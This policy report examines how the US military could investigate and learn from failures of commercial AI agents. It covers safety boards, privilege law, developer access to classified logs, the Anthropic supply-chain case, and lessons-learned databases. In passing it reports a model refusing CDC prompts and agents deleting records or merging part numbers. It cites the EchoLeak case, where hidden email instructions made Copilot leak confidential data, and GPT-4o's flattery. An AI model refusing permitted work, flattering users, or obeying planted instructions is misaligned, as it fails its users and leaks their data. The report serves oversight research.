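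The *safety investigation board* then takes over. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the service's fighters, describes the process in *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). A senior officer leads a team of specialists, who have roughly thirty days. They spend the first week to ten days gathering facts and interviewing witnesses, then about two more weeks on findings and recommendations. The Air Force Safety Center says investigations take one to three months. The board's only purpose is to prevent another mishap, so it can rely on professional judgment without meeting a heavy burden of proof.

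One to three months is quick for a crash investigation, but if new commercial AI models arrive as quickly as the House committee wants, the wing could be using a different one by the time the board reports. The board's finding would still be useful if the agent's permissions caused the failure. If the model caused it, someone would have to test whether the new version had the same fault.

The board would also have trouble examining the model. When a board suspects a mechanical part, it can send the part to a repair depot, which must return its technical report within 15 days for the most serious mishaps. Only the developer could examine a closed commercial model in a comparable way. The board can ask the company's engineers for help, but the Air Force does not let contractors serve as primary board members.

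Boards must rank their remedies in a fixed order: design changes, safety devices, warning devices, and finally training and new procedures. Removing the agent's ability to delete records would be a design change, and requiring a person to approve each deletion would probably count as a safety device. Telling planners to be more careful would rank last. The order is sensible because tired people forget their training, but the most fundamental design change would be to the model itself, and the Air Force cannot order that change from any office under its command.

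After the investigation, the board presents its case to the *convening authority*, usually the head of a major command for a Class A mishap. This officer can accept the results, ask for more work, or order a new board to start again. Each accepted recommendation goes to an office that can carry it out. That office must carry it out as written, take a different action, or accept the risk and do nothing. This can take weeks to years.

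In fiscal 2021, Air Force offices closed 841 recommendations and carried out 79% of them, or about 660, as written, according to the Air Force Safety Center. No AI company has published a comparable record. For the other 180 or so, the offices either took a different action, which may have been better in some cases, or decided to do nothing. The percentage excludes recommendations that were still open, and those that were closed may not have been effective. The Department of Defense requires a competent authority to validate and monitor corrective actions until they are complete, but a count of completed actions does not measure whether the same kind of accident happened again.

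For Class A and B mishaps that involve weapons, materiel or information systems, the safety report must also include an analysis of the contributing hazards by the office that manages the system. This requirement covers information systems, so a board could trace a crash to software. But it is less clear who should write the analysis if the system is a commercial model that thousands of offices reach through a portal, because the portal's managers know how people use the agent, while the developer knows how it was trained.

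### The investigation that the public can read

The safety board's report stays inside the military. A second inquiry into the same event gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public release. The Department of Defense calls this a legal investigation, and in aircraft cases the Air Force calls the panel an *accident investigation board*. The department requires a legal investigation after the loss of an aircraft, after friendly fire, and when officials expect a lawsuit, disciplinary action or strong public interest. Safety investigators cannot also conduct the legal investigation.

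The two boards share facts but not conclusions. Air Combat Command divides each safety report into a factual part and a privileged part. The accident board receives the factual part and includes all of it in its own public report. It does not receive the privileged part, which contains the confidential testimony and the safety board's deliberations.

Section 2254 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, requires the services to release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other facts to the public on request, even before the accident report is finished. This applies only to material that could be released with the final report, and only if releasing it early would not undermine the investigation or compromise national security. The final report must give the investigators' opinion of the cause if they have enough evidence for one. Otherwise,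 it must describe any factors they believe contributed substantially. Courts may not consider these opinions as evidence, so investigators can blame the Air Force without their opinion deciding a lawsuit against it.

In the invented jet crash, the public would probably learn that the inspection dates were missing and that an agent had deleted them. If the log was unclassified, a reporter could ask for it. Without the crash, section 2254 would not apply, because it covers only aircraft accidents. A database deletion that counted as a mishap could still get a legal investigation if officials expected strong public interest. But the releasable report would then depend partly on publicity, which a deletion unknown outside the base is unlikely to attract.

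### Why the military keeps safety testimony secret

The legal basis for safety privilege comes from *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963). Jack Machin, the only survivor of a 1956 B-25 bomber crash, sued United Aircraft, which had made the propeller assemblies, and demanded the Air Force's report on the crash. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the Air Force withhold most of it.

The Air Force's inspector general had argued that investigators could not compel testimony and got honest answers by promising to use them only for flight safety. The inspector general also argued that manufacturers' representatives, who helped investigators, could not be expected to find fault with their own companies if injured people could use their reports in court. The court agreed that forced disclosure could hamper an important government program. It protected private witnesses' testimony, any conclusions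 based on that testimony, and the Air Force's deliberations and recommendations on policy.

But the privilege did not cover the findings of Air Force mechanics who examined the wreckage, because the court thought they would work just as carefully if their findings might appear in court. The Air Force then offered to hand over the mechanics' facts without their opinions. The court rejected the offer, holding that opinions about defects in the propellers were not privileged either and that a judge should decide what was. It distinguished this privilege from the state secrets privilege, under which the Supreme Court had allowed the Air Force to withhold a different crash report without showing it to a judge.

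Two decades later, the makers of a pilot's ejection equipment used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements by the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, and by an airman who had helped rig the equipment. Hoover had sued the companies over serious injuries he suffered when he ejected after an engine failure. In its brief, *United States of America v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1983), the Justice Department argued that disclosure would give the public little new information and reduce what the military learned, because witnesses who knew that their statements could be released would tell the safety board only what they already told the public inquiry.

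The government's best evidence was a comparison of witness statements from hundreds of cases. Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer and now a justice, described it to the Supreme Court at the argument in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corporation* (1984). He said Air Force investigators had compared what the same witnesses told both boards about the same accidents, and that the witnesses had frequently given the safety board valuable information they kept from the accident board. He likened the accident board to a control group.

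The justices were skeptical. Justice Rehnquist established that witnesses testified under oath only to the accident board, and Alito then had to explain why they would tell more to the safety board. Chief Justice Burger suggested that one board might ask better questions. Alito replied that experienced officers sat on both, and that some witnesses had reread their safety statements before testifying to the accident board. The Court ruled for the government later that year.

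The comparison is good evidence that confidentiality produces more information, but Alito's phrase "almost scientific precision" is too strong. The Air Force chose the cases and judged the differences, and it wanted to keep the privilege. Witnesses also usually spoke to the safety board first, so some may have said less the second time because they were tired of the subject. These problems probably don't explain the whole difference, because people whose careers are at risk have an obvious reason to hold back.

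Witnesses who speak without such a promise can later face charges, as two Marine captains did on Guam. In August 1991, a concussion grenade killed an Air Force participant in a training exercise there. According to the Court of Military Appeals' opinion in *Cunningham v. Gilevich* (1992), a colonel urged the captains to testify to investigators, telling one that he had "nothing to hide and nothing to fear". Both testified to two boards, neither of which was a safety board. The following January, the military charged them with manslaughter by culpable negligence, among other offenses, and their statements became part of the pretrial investigation. A lawyer for one of them later said that his client would never have spoken if the lawyer had known what would follow.

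An operator whose agent had nominated the wrong building would be in much the same position as those captains. The log could show what the agent did, but only the operator could explain why he had given it so much access, or admit that he had stopped reading its output weeks earlier. Investigators would need that admission to prevent a repeat, but people do not volunteer such things under oath.

The Air Force often could not promise witnesses confidentiality after an agent error. It authorizes such promises in aviation, space, guided missile, directed energy, nuclear and friendly-fire investigations, but not for ground mishaps. Deleting the database would be a ground mishap, if it counted as a mishap at all. The investigation would still be privileged, so outsiders could not see the board's analysis, but the planner could not be promised that his statements would stay confidential. The Air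 Force's chief of safety or the Safety Center's vice commander can make an exception for complex systems when a critical witness will not talk without a promise. An AI agent might qualify, but someone would have to request the exception.

### What the privilege costs

Safety privilege can obstruct prosecutions. Prosecutors may not use privileged statements as evidence, and Air Force commanders may not use a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. Legal investigators must therefore gather the facts again, from witnesses who now have more reason to be careful. If safety investigators discover that a crime caused the mishap, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the officer who convened them. That officer decides whether the safety investigation continues.

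During a trial, a defendant can also use a federal law called the Jencks Act to demand earlier statements by the government's witnesses. If a witness spoke to a safety board in confidence, the judge may order limited disclosure to keep the trial fair, and the head of the service may then consider releasing the material under protective measures. If the government refuses to comply, the act requires the judge to strike the witness's testimony or declare a mistrial. The military may therefore have to choose between keeping its promise of confidentiality to a witness and convicting the defendant.

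Less formal assurances can also delay a case. The Guam captains argued that their commanders had in effect granted them immunity, and the Court of Military Appeals halted their court-martial in August 1992 while it considered the claim. The dispute did not involve the safety privilege, but it illustrates why the Department of Defense insists that promises of confidentiality be explicit and documented.

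The privilege also makes a board's conclusions hard to check. In the *Weber* case, the companies Hoover was suing over his ejection could not read what he had told the safety board about it. Congress has little more access. The chair or the senior minority member of an armed services committee may personally request a briefing and read parts of a report there, but neither may share the privileged information with other members of Congress or staff. After 30 years the services may release a safety report's findings, but the confidential testimony stays secret.

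This matters for agents because the first diagnosis of a failure can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. A safety board could make a similar mistake, blaming a planner for a vague instruction when the model would have deleted the database even if the instruction had been clear. Other safety officials might catch the error, but an independent researcher could not challenge the analysis without being able to read it.

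Under the department's instruction, animations made only from a flight recorder's raw data are not privileged, but reenactments made for the investigators' own analysis are. An agent's log is much like a flight recorder's data, so it could probably go to the accident board and, if nothing in it was classified or otherwise protected, to the public. If the investigators reran the agent with altered evidence, as Anthropic did to correct its diagnosis, the results would probably be privileged. Outsiders who wanted to check the diagnosis might get the log but have to repeat the experiment themselves.

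### Whether a developer could read a finding about its own model

The department lets contractors read some privileged material, so a developer could in principle learn what a safety board found wrong with its model. Under Enclosure 5 of the instruction, a service "may" grant access for a stated safety purpose connected to a specific project or contract, so it can also refuse. The Air Force applies the rule to companies that designed, built, maintained or operated its equipment and need the information to correct defects.

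The company must first sign a nondisclosure agreement that identifies the information, explains why the company needs it and sets rules for copying it. Every employee who will see the material signs a similar agreement. The company must limit access to employees who need to know, pass any press or public-records requests to the military, and return or destroy the material when it is no longer needed. A company that breaks the agreement can lose its access.

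Contractors cannot see confidential testimony unless they are directly supporting the investigation. A developer's engineers might therefore read that their model had violated a restriction on deleting files, but not a planner's account of how he had worded the request. Often the log would contain the request, so the engineers would not need his account, but they would miss any habits he had admitted to that the log did not capture, such as approving every prompt without reading it.

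The Air Force also bars company general counsel's offices and public relations staff from seeing privileged information. The rule keeps safety findings out of lawsuits and press releases. It would be awkward for AI developers, whose lawyers and communications staff often help decide how to respond to an incident. OpenAI's legal and communications staff, for example, reviewed what METR could publish about one of its models. Engineers would have to fix the fault without showing those colleagues the finding.

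Companies that supply a model do not always have a contract with the military. Anthropic's models first reached classified networks through Palantir, and in such an arrangement the intermediary is the obvious company to sign the agreement. The instruction refers to the department's contractors, so a developer without a direct contract might need its own agreement or have to rely on a summary from the intermediary. A service could solve this in the original contract, before anything goes wrong.

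The harder problem is what the developer may do with the finding, because it must agree to use privileged information solely to meet the requirements of its contract. Repairing the military's version clearly qualifies. But the developer may sell nearly the same model to hospitals and banks, and its engineers cannot forget what they have read when they train the next version. The instruction does not cover a model sold to both military and civilian customers. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep the military repair separate, which would leave the fault in other customers' versions.

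A safety center can avoid many of these restrictions by *sanitizing* a report, which means removing whatever would identify the mishap or a confidential witness. The findings and recommendations are then no longer privileged. Investigators must remove a damaged aircraft's serial number, but the center could probably leave in a model's version number, which the developer would need. Thousands of offices may use the same version, so the number is more like an aircraft type than a serial number. Sanitizing does not remove classification, and it fails if the mishap is so well known that the sequence of events identifies it.

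The Air Force already has a way to warn civilians about some products they share with the military. When an investigation finds critical safety information about a military version of a civil aircraft, the Safety Center must send whatever would promote aviation safety, without the privileged parts, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Transportation Safety Board or both. An airline that flies the same type can therefore learn from a military crash without seeing the safety report. This works because those agencies are already responsible for warning airlines, but the rule covers only aviation. If a safety board traced a crash to a commercial AI model, the rule would not make anyone responsible for warning a hospital that used the same model.

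## What developers can see when agents run on classified networks

A safety board that suspects a commercial AI model contributed to a failure needs the developer's help, and the developer needs evidence to provide it. When an agent fails at a private company, the developer often has the evidence already or can ask the customer for it. On a classified network, the record of what the agent did may be Secret, while the developer keeps the records of how it trained the model, so neither side can finish the diagnosis alone.

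### What a diagnosis needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to agent failures. It looks for a chain of causes and sorts them into three groups. *System factors* come from how people built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its *scaffolding*, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, an outdated document or more access than the agent needed. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handled the job, such as overlooking or misinterpreting something, choosing a bad plan or carrying out a good plan badly. The term describes behavior and does not assume that agents think as people do.

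Suppose the supply office whose agent merged two part numbers works on a Secret network because it supports a deployment. Training may have left the model prone to treating nearly identical codes as one. The office may have let the agent overwrite records it only needed to read. The agent may have distinguished the two numbers but dismissed one as a typing error. All three problems could exist at once, and different people would have to fix them. For example, whoever wrote the scaffolding could make it reject any change that deletes a part number.

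Investigators need three kinds of evidence to find the causes of a failure. *Activity logs* record the agent's inputs and outputs, including the prompts, the documents it read, its written reasoning and its actions. *System documentation and access* covers the training records, the change history, the exact version and settings, and the ability to run the same model again. *Tool information* covers the programs and databases the agent used, its permissions, and any errors returned.

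In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, training records help identify only system factors, and tool information helps identify only contextual factors. The agent's reasoning and actions can help identify factors in every group, so an investigator who can get only one thing should probably ask for that part of the log. The investigator should still check the reasoning, for example by rerunning the same model, as Anthropic did after the break-ins.

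A flaw called EchoLeak shows how much people can learn about a failure without the log. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues used the public advisories to list plausible causes in all three groups, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. A developer without access to a military log would have the same difficulty, although it would know its own model much better.

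### Who holds the evidence

When a commercial agent fails, the developer can often find the log. A user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which staff can use to find the records. But Anthropic's default in 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, was to store inputs and outputs for only 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both companies also let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely.

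To a developer, a bank with a no-storage agreement looks rather like a classified network. But if the bank kept its own log, it can decide to send it to the developer, while a supply clerk cannot make that decision about a Secret log.

The table compares the two settings. Its last column rests partly on inference from Anthropic's case, and the details would vary between contracts.

| Evidence | Commercial deployment | Classified network |
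|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer, the customer or both, often for a limited time | The department or its contractor; the log may be classified |
| Training records and change history | The developer | The developer |
| Scaffolding | The developer, or the company that built the agent | The contractor or the military office that built the agent |
| A copy of the model to rerun | The developer | The department, and probably the developer too |
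| Tool information | Split between the developer and the customer | The office that connected the tools, some of which may be classified |

A log from a Secret network is not always Secret. If the clerk's prompts contain only ordinary part numbers, an official may be able to release it. But agents often restate the request in their reasoning and quote documents they have read, so a classified sentence deleted from the prompt may still appear, reworded, a few lines later. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports. This would work well for the parts mix-up, but for the wrongly nominated building, the redactions might remove the details that explain the confusion.

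Developers can find and study some faults in a military model without military logs, because a fault that comes from general training will probably affect civilian customers as well. Even then, the cause may be hard to find. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could not be sure why, even with full access to its own system. It suspected that several changes that had looked beneficial separately had combined badly. Developers are most likely to miss faults that depend on something only the military has, such as a specialized version of the model, a classified database or the task of ranking targets.

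### Anthropic's models after delivery

National-security users have run Claude Gov, a specialized family of Anthropic's models, on partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company built these models using direct feedback from security agencies. The models handle classified documents better than the commercial versions and refuse fewer military requests.

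Once the department deploys one of these models on a classified system, Anthropic cannot access it, see how the department uses it, alter it, or shut it down. It also cannot run software that monitors the model while it operates. The company told the D.C. Circuit this in April, in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), while challenging the department's decision to blacklist it. In practice, Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment.

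Anthropic had a motive to stress how little access it had, because the department had alleged that it could interfere with operations. But the government did not dispute the main facts in a parallel case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. The judge also found that Anthropic could not view the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a limited monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot stop the model. The government's side may therefore have a record of which prompts looked risky, though it is unclear whether anyone studies it.

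Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon can give its cleared engineers supervised access to a deployed model. They could presumably read a Secret log on the same terms. But the Pentagon would first have to notice a fault and decide to contact the developer. Bills in Congress would require developers to report faults to the Pentagon, but a developer in Anthropic's position could report only those it had seen outside the classified networks.

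The California judge also noted that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Anthropic presented this as proof of a good relationship, but it is slightly alarming for anyone interested in learning from failure. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Staff may have corrected Claude's mistakes on the spot, or sent suggestions that Anthropic did not count as negative feedback. Anthropic probably never learned of many mistakes.

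In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and other companies to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission. Users easily notice a refusal because they get no answer, and they can report it more easily when the prompts are not on a classified network.

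### OpenAI's cloud service

OpenAI reached an agreement on classified use on February 27, the day the department's deadline for Anthropic expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) described a different arrangement, in which the model stays in the cloud and OpenAI runs the safety software around it. That software includes *classifiers*, programs that detect particular kinds of content, which OpenAI can update. Cleared OpenAI engineers assist the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI said this setup would let it verify for itself that the department was respecting three limits, which bar using the model for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions.

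If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI should learn more than Anthropic could, because verifying how customers use a model requires learning something about what they ask it to do. A cleared researcher who read a flagged exchange would see part of the log and could compare it with the company's training records, so one person would have both kinds of evidence needed to diagnose a failure.

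But the researcher would see only what the software flagged. A classifier built to detect domestic surveillance would not flag an agent that merged two part numbers, so someone in the supply office would still have to report the mix-up, just as with Claude.

Much of this remains unverified. The contract passages OpenAI published cover permitted uses and surveillance, not the safety software or the cleared staff. OpenAI described those in its own words while explaining why it had signed a deal when its rival had not. It is unclear whether prompts or logs ever leave the classified side, how many employees can read them, and whether those employees can enter compartments. "In the loop" could mean reading flagged exchanges every day or joining a monthly call. The agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new one.

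It is harder to establish what other suppliers can see. According to Anthropic, the department gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements similar to Anthropic's in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. That language covers how the department may use a model. It does not determine the developer's access to records, so Google could accept it and receive every log or none.

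OpenAI asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms it had, but the request doesn't show that any other company received them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud services, so their employees may already maintain some of the servers that hold the logs, but that work doesn't entitle them to read the logs.

### Getting a failure out

Suppose a technician in the supply office traces an empty shelf to the agent. She saves the log, the settings and the exact version of the model. If the log is Secret, either cleared engineers must read it on site, or someone must write an unclassified version for the developer.

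Cleared engineers would learn the most, but they could not take the text back to their ordinary office. The company also could not safely use it to train a commercial model, because models sometimes memorize their training data and reproduce it later. Ezell and colleagues recount that The New York Times found one of OpenAI's models could reproduce many of the newspaper's articles. A commercial model trained on a Secret log might repeat part of it to a user without clearance. The developer could in principle train a military version inside a classified facility, but the fault would remain in the version civilian customers use.

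The technician could create an unclassified version of the task with invented part numbers and stock levels. If the agent merges the invented numbers too, the developer gets a test that it can use freely and can train on many variations of it. She learns little if the agent handles them correctly, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the imitation may have removed whatever triggered the error. She would have to run it many times and change one detail at a time, which is closer to research than to supply work.

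Anthropic could take over some of that research. It trained Claude Gov, so it presumably has a copy to run outside the classified network. It would not have the office's database or scaffolding, so a failure that depended on either might not recur in its tests. Investigators on the classified side can rerun the agent in its real environment, even months later if nobody has replaced the model, because a deployed model does not change.

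The report may also stop at a contractor. Anthropic only provides the model on the department's systems, either to the department or to a main contractor, so the supply office would naturally complain to whoever built the agent. The contractor might adjust the scaffolding, see the error disappear and close the case without telling Anthropic. Contractors can sometimes read safety boards' findings, but boards will never investigate most agent errors, so everyday complaints matter more.

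### Getting a fix in

Secrecy causes fewer problems when lessons pass from civilian developers to the military, because those lessons contain nothing classified. Anyone in the Pentagon could have read Anthropic's published July account of the break-ins and checked the department's own test environments. A developer can also warn everyone who received a particular version without knowing how they use it. If the developer warns that the model sometimes merges similar codes, the supply office can respond the same day by removing the agent's permission to edit records.

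Repairing the model takes longer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in its August order that Claude's deployed copies are static. They neither degrade nor improve over time. Anthropic cannot patch them like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely.

If Anthropic fixed the part-number fault in commercial Claude, it would still have to make sure the fix worked in Claude Gov, whose specialized training might weaken it. Cloud providers and the department would then test the new version. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

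It is unclear how long this takes. Until it is done, people on the classified network keep using a model with a fault that the developer has already fixed for everyone else. A commercial customer that postpones an upgrade can have the same problem, but it can usually choose to upgrade sooner.

Secrecy can also weaken the tests of a new version, because the evaluators who approve it need to know about the old failure to test for it. If the log of the wrongly nominated building is in a compartment they cannot access, they may approve a replacement that makes the same mistake. Anthropic could not warn them, because it would not have seen the log either. Once the replacement was in use, Anthropic would not know whether its correction had worked unless someone told it.

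Some repairs work outside the model, like the blocking monitor Anthropic built after the break-ins. Anthropic could not operate such a monitor on the department's classified systems, so the department or a contractor would have to install and maintain it. OpenAI says it could update its classifiers itself. This may be the biggest practical advantage of OpenAI's arrangement for faults that a classifier can catch, although the department might still insist on approving each update.

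### The case for keeping developers at a distance

The department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two contractual limits, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or its *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

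On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude so it would not perform functions the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic lost the case even though it had no back door. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reasoning, the risk comes from new versions, which are also how repairs are delivered. A version that no longer merges part numbers could also contain a change that the department never asked for.

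Testing before deployment is a limited safeguard because evaluators can try only a small share of the requests that a model will receive. They could miss a change that appears only in rare situations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was less worried about this, noting that the government's record did not include an explanation of why the department's tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. In August, the court set aside the other designation. The two rulings are compatible because the law in the California case defines supply chain risk more narrowly.

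The appeals court decided whether the department could exclude a supplier. It did not rule on who may read a log, but its reasoning gives officials grounds for telling suppliers less. A company that knows how the military uses its model could change the model to interfere with a particular operation. A more ordinary concern is that each additional person who reads an operational log could leak it. These are good reasons to protect records about targets, but weak reasons to withhold a log about spare parts.

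Excluding a developer also has drawbacks. In early March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This gets rid of the model's faults, but staff will have to discover the replacement's faults from scratch. Nobody would have much reason to send Anthropic the old logs, even if they contained evidence of a fault that civilian versions of Claude still had. Research may also suffer. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Amodei wrote in February that the department had not accepted.

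Suppliers may also learn from the dispute not to ask questions. Michael distrusted Anthropic partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. To learn from a failure, a developer has to ask how people were using the model, but after this episode a cautious lawyer might advise against asking.

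Even a sensible repair could cause legal trouble for a developer. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition of the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Suppose a developer learns about the wrongly nominated building and trains its next model to refuse whenever two buildings have similar descriptions. The model would be safer, but it would also refuse to do something the department may want. The developer would probably avoid legal trouble if it explained the change and got the department's agreement, but it might not if it included the change in a general safety update without mentioning it.

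Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

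The department could avoid some of these drawbacks by showing cleared engineers the records of failures, because reading a log does not let anyone change a model. It could still test every new version before installing it. Like cleared employees of other contractors, the engineers would learn something about military operations and would have to protect it under the same rules.

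## How reports travel between units, services and secret programs

Other offices that run the same model can guard against a known fault without waiting for the developer to fix it, but only if they hear about it. The armed services run lessons-learned centers to spread word of such faults. These centers suit most agent errors better than safety boards do, because people can learn from an event even if it caused no damage.

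### From observation to lesson

The Center for Army Lessons Learned collects observations for the U.S. Army, and all the services can share theirs through a database called the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS). The regulation for the Army's program, *AR 11–33* (2022), has separate chapters on the lesson managers in each organization and the administrators of the database.

The War Department divides the joint program into five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. In the discovery phase, the technician who found the empty shelf might write an *observation*, a first-hand account of what happened, which her lesson manager would enter in JLLIS. To validate the observation, someone must then check that it is accurate and matters to other offices. If she wrote that the agent "can't read part numbers", for example, her claim might be too broad.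 In the resolution phase, an office with the authority to fix the problem does so, perhaps by changing the portal to require a person's approval before an agent overwrites records. Evaluation is a check that the change worked, and dissemination spreads the result to units that could have the same problem.

Only people with a Common Access Card, the department's identity card, can open JLLIS. A developer's engineer without a card would need someone to forward the lesson.

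### Gaps in the lessons database

The database is useful only if units put their observations into it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires combatant commands to share observations through JLLIS within 45 days of an operation or exercise. Even 45 days is slow for AI, given how quickly new models arrive.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how well units followed the rule while training Ukrainian soldiers, mainly in Germany. GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) found that the units often did not record their observations. Only about half of the more than 30 Army organizations involved submitted any between October 2023 and April 2024. The Joint Multinational Training Group–Ukraine, which delivered training, entered none in the first three months of 2024.

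Many people may not have known about the rule. GAO reviewed 26 documents that governed the training. Ten covered lessons-learned procedures in general, and only three mentioned the importance of using JLLIS. A clerk who uses an agent is even less likely to know about the rule, because few people would think of reconciling spare-parts records as an operation or exercise.

Even the observations that units write down can be hard to combine. A new task force took over the training group every nine months, and each one changed how it assessed the trainees. The latest completely redesigned its predecessor's form to make the results more statistically accurate. Each change may have been an improvement, but together they made the records hard to compare over time. Reports of agent failures would have the same problem if one office recorded the model version and the office that replaced it did not.

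Validation causes delays too. The Defense Security Cooperation University, a Pentagon school, had about 20 Ukraine-related observations in JLLIS by June 2024, but staff still had to draft and validate a significant number of them. The university doesn't make observations widely visible until it has validated them. This protects readers from bad advice, but when other offices can guard against a fault in minutes, a short warning labeled "unconfirmed" would probably be more useful.

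Some lessons did get through. The Army added more trench warfare and drones to its large exercises because of what its trainers had learned from the Ukrainians. But anyone who followed the war could see that drones mattered. A fault that merges similar part numbers is much harder to notice, so learning about it depends more on somebody filing a report.

US European Command, which oversaw the training, later revised its instruction to put a named director in charge of the database at the command and to have subordinate organizations record their lessons in it. GAO closed its recommendation after reviewing the new instruction, which doesn't show whether units now record more lessons.

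### Lessons from buying AI

European Command's subordinates had a rule, although many of their orders left it out. The Defense Department had no rule requiring it to collect lessons from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from such purchases. Officials said their policies did not require it, and the auditors confirmed this by reading the policies.

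The White House budget office had told agencies in April 2025 to share what they learned through an online repository that GSA would develop, but GSA itself was not prepared to contribute.

One of the civilian cases resembles the parts mix-up. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a commercial model to find damaged buildings in aerial images. Staff noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwellings apart, and they told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere in the country might have had to discover the fault again. The agency had retired the tool by February 2026.

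FEMA also could not share the model's outputs with other federal and state agencies because it had not obtained certain data rights in the contract. A military office could have the same problem with an agent's logs, even if nothing in them was classified.

VA missed a similar opportunity. It tried using an AI system to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, but dropped it in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although VA was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.

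The Pentagon's Maven program uses AI to find possible targets in imagery for people to assess. Its early contracts lacked the requirements that officials needed to hold vendors accountable, so officials wrote better requirements into later contracts. But other buyers had no regular way to learn from Maven. Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had to figure out on their own how to buy AI. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for a toolkit with standard contract language, but the toolkit was reportedly still in development in September 2025.

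VA and FEMA do mostly unclassified work, yet they collected lessons no more systematically than the Pentagon did, so classification is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in the Pentagon's collection. This evidence is limited because the 13 purchases are not a representative sample and lessons about contracts differ from reports of agent failures. The Pentagon agreed to require officials to collect lessons and send them to the repository.

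### How separation hides a pattern

Even if every unit recorded its failures, barriers between units could hide a shared fault. One failure may look like bad luck, and people often need to see several before they suspect a common cause.

Suppose an agent runs in 12 compartments and has the same failure 12 times a year across all of them. Whoever reads the reports needs to see three to recognize the pattern. Either one office reads all the reports, or each compartment reads only its own.

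Assume that the failures occur independently, at a steady rate, and are equally likely in each compartment. The number of failures in a given period then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counting independent events. If readers expect an average of $\mu$ reports in that period, the chance of at least three is

$$P(N \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-\mu}\left(1 + \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{2}\right)$$

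In three months the pooled office receives three reports on average. Its chance of receiving at least three is $1 - 0.0498 \times 8.5$, or about 58%, where the subtracted part is the chance of receiving zero, one or two. A single compartment receives a quarter of a report on average and has a 0.2% chance of receiving at least three. The chance that at least one of the 12 compartments receives at least three is $1 - 0.9978^{12}$, or about 2.6%.

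The table also includes a compromise in which the compartments form three groups of four, and each group shares its reports.

| Time elapsed | One pooled office | At least one of three groups | At least one of 12 separate compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 58% | 22% | 2.6% |
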